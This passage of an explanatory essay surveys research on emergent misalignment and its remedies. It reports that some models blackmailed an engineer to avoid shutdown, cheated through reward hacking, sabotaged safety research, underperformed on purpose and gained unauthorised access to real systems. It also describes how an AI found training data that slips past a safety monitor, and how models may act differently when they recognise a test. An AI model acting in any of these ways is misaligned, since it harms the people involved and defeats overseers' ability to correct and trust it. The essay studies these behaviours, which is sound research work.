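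Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that they describe as misaligned personas. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly, and activating it artificially made the original model misaligned too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that the pretraining documents that activate this feature most contain quotations from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which suggests that the model did not have to relearn its values from scratch.

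What the models write sometimes fits this account. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans mentions a model that wrote of needing to adopt a "bad boy persona". But villains in fiction may be only part of the explanation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that traced persona features back to pretraining documents. In that work, text formatted as instructions and responses, or phrased like a model's output, seemed important for turning those features into misaligned behaviour.

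Li and colleagues argue against the idea of a general evil character. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how far its internal representation of each test question lay from the average of the training questions. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that average. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relation, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of neighbouring questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relation for a single question is probably weaker.

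A model that simply acted evil should do so regardless of this distance. When Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged close to 0 but ranged from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another, so the contrast is less clear than the average makes it look.

Their other evidence concerns *directions*, patterns of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or remove. Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared a single direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for bad medical and bad financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. Between medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. They then removed directions from the Olmo model they had trained on medical advice:

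| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from insecure code | 15.3% |

If both datasets had brought out the same character in the same way, removing either direction should have helped.

The same training content caused about half as much misalignment when Li and colleagues presented it as code instead of as requests for advice. Adding a few random characters or word fragments to the end of a test question changed the average harmfulness of the answers by between 52 and 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. A misalignment rate measured with eight fixed questions could therefore be quite different if the questions were worded slightly differently.

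These results show that "the model became evil" is a poor prediction of where a model will misbehave. A situation's distance from the training data is a better predictor, as one would expect of a fitted function that treats similar inputs alike. The model could still be imitating a character, such as a malicious writer, mainly in situations that resemble its training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Whether the model is imitating a character or only fitting a function, what it learned in pretraining determines which new situations count as similar.

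### Cheating with permission

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can go on to deceive, and that some of this behaviour survives later safety training.

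A November 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid found such an effect in reinforcement learning. Evans says in the 80,000 Hours interview that the model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers let it help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage.

One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, leaves the cheating in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for it. With that instruction, cheating fits an obedient assistant rather than a dishonest one acting against the user's wishes. Researchers hope the model will then associate cheating with the request, and won't cheat or misbehave in other ways without it.

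This partly works. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of reward hacking that came with such an instruction. Even with the instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions about 7% of the time, no more than a model without this training. When the training data also included harmless examples without the instruction, the rate rose to 16% with the instruction present and stayed the same under an ordinary prompt.

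Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression to explain the surprising result that good examples can make a model worse. It works like the earlier example of the coin and the end of the level. Suppose the model's tendency to misbehave is *a* when it is doing the training task, plus *b* when a certain cue is present, in this case the instruction to cheat.

| Situation | Training task? | Cue? | Predicted tendency | Target |
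|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad training example | Yes | Yes | a + b | 1 |
| Harmless training example | Yes | No | a | 0 |
| New question with the cue | No | Yes | b | None |

Any a and b that add up to 1 fit the bad examples alone. If the task is three times as strong a signal as the cue, training on those examples ends at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the cue has little effect on a new question. Adding the harmless examples forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the cue brings out the full behaviour on a new question.

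In CoinRun, a few extra levels were enough to make the agent pursue the coin. Here the extra examples also settle an ambiguity, but in favour of an unwanted rule. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with harmless traits, such as a 19th-century manner of speaking. A model spoke this way in 8% of its answers to a particular user name before they added clean data and in 72% afterwards. The same examples can be almost harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, so developers can't judge them reliably by checking them one at a time.

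Checking can also fail because someone is trying to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude search for training data that would pass a safety monitor but still teach a small research model to misbehave. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded. As with reward models, a long search against a fixed judge found the judge's mistakes. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic uses such monitors as only one of several defences.

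### Teaching the reasons

Good behaviour can also spread to new situations. Evans calls this "emergent alignment", by analogy with emergent misalignment. The most detailed evidence for it comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people.

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think that in such unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

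They then compared different kinds of additional training for Claude Sonnet 4. The figures are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in very similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
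| More examples with such discussion | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, the model still misbehaved two thirds as often as before, which is surprising because it had seen about 10,000 examples of almost exactly the right behaviour. The training in the last row worked surprisingly well, given that in those examples the user has to make the difficult decision and the model only gives advice.

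In the final step of making this dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. Without that step, training on the advice reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. A refusal that explains why blackmail is wrong may carry over better than a bare refusal because it fits fewer possible rules. For example, a bare refusal also fits the rule "refuse when an email mentions an affair". The rewritten answers probably differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

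The advice data also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment. Training on situations like those in the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, rather than on conversations, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the researchers tested this only with tasks meant to make the model less harmful. They don't claim that it would survive training that rewards cheating. They also can't fully explain why documents work better than conversations, and they still found a difference between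 what a model wrote about Claude's beliefs and what it wrote about its own.

Other trained improvements have carried over to new situations. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods to reduce ten common failures in models, such as deception and flattery. The best method still helped in a separate test with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias also fell in situations outside the training data.

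None of this has solved the problem. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations with models from six developers to look for harmful behaviour by autonomous agents, and it still found some.

### When a test looks like a test

Most of this evidence comes from artificial situations, and a model that can recognise them may behave differently in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies nine out of ten test runs as tests, the measured rate is 1%. In real use, which it rarely classifies as a test, the rate is close to 10%. Running more of the same tests would make the 1% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in real use.

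If all the training examples resemble the test, they fit both "never blackmail anyone" and "never blackmail anyone in a scenario like this one". Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on such examples can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Their own experiments used models whose pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail tests, so the models couldn't recognise the tests from memory, though they could still have noticed that the situation looked contrived.

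Some recent models write about how training will score or change them. The forum post *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects examples. In one, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 decided against a dishonest trick because it "could poison training data". In another, Claude Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer to a training problem was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it over the honest answer. The post also mentions OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research. These selected cases don't show how common such reasoning is. But when a model behaves well because it expects its answer to influence training, the answer is weaker evidence of what it would do when it expects no training.

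The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.
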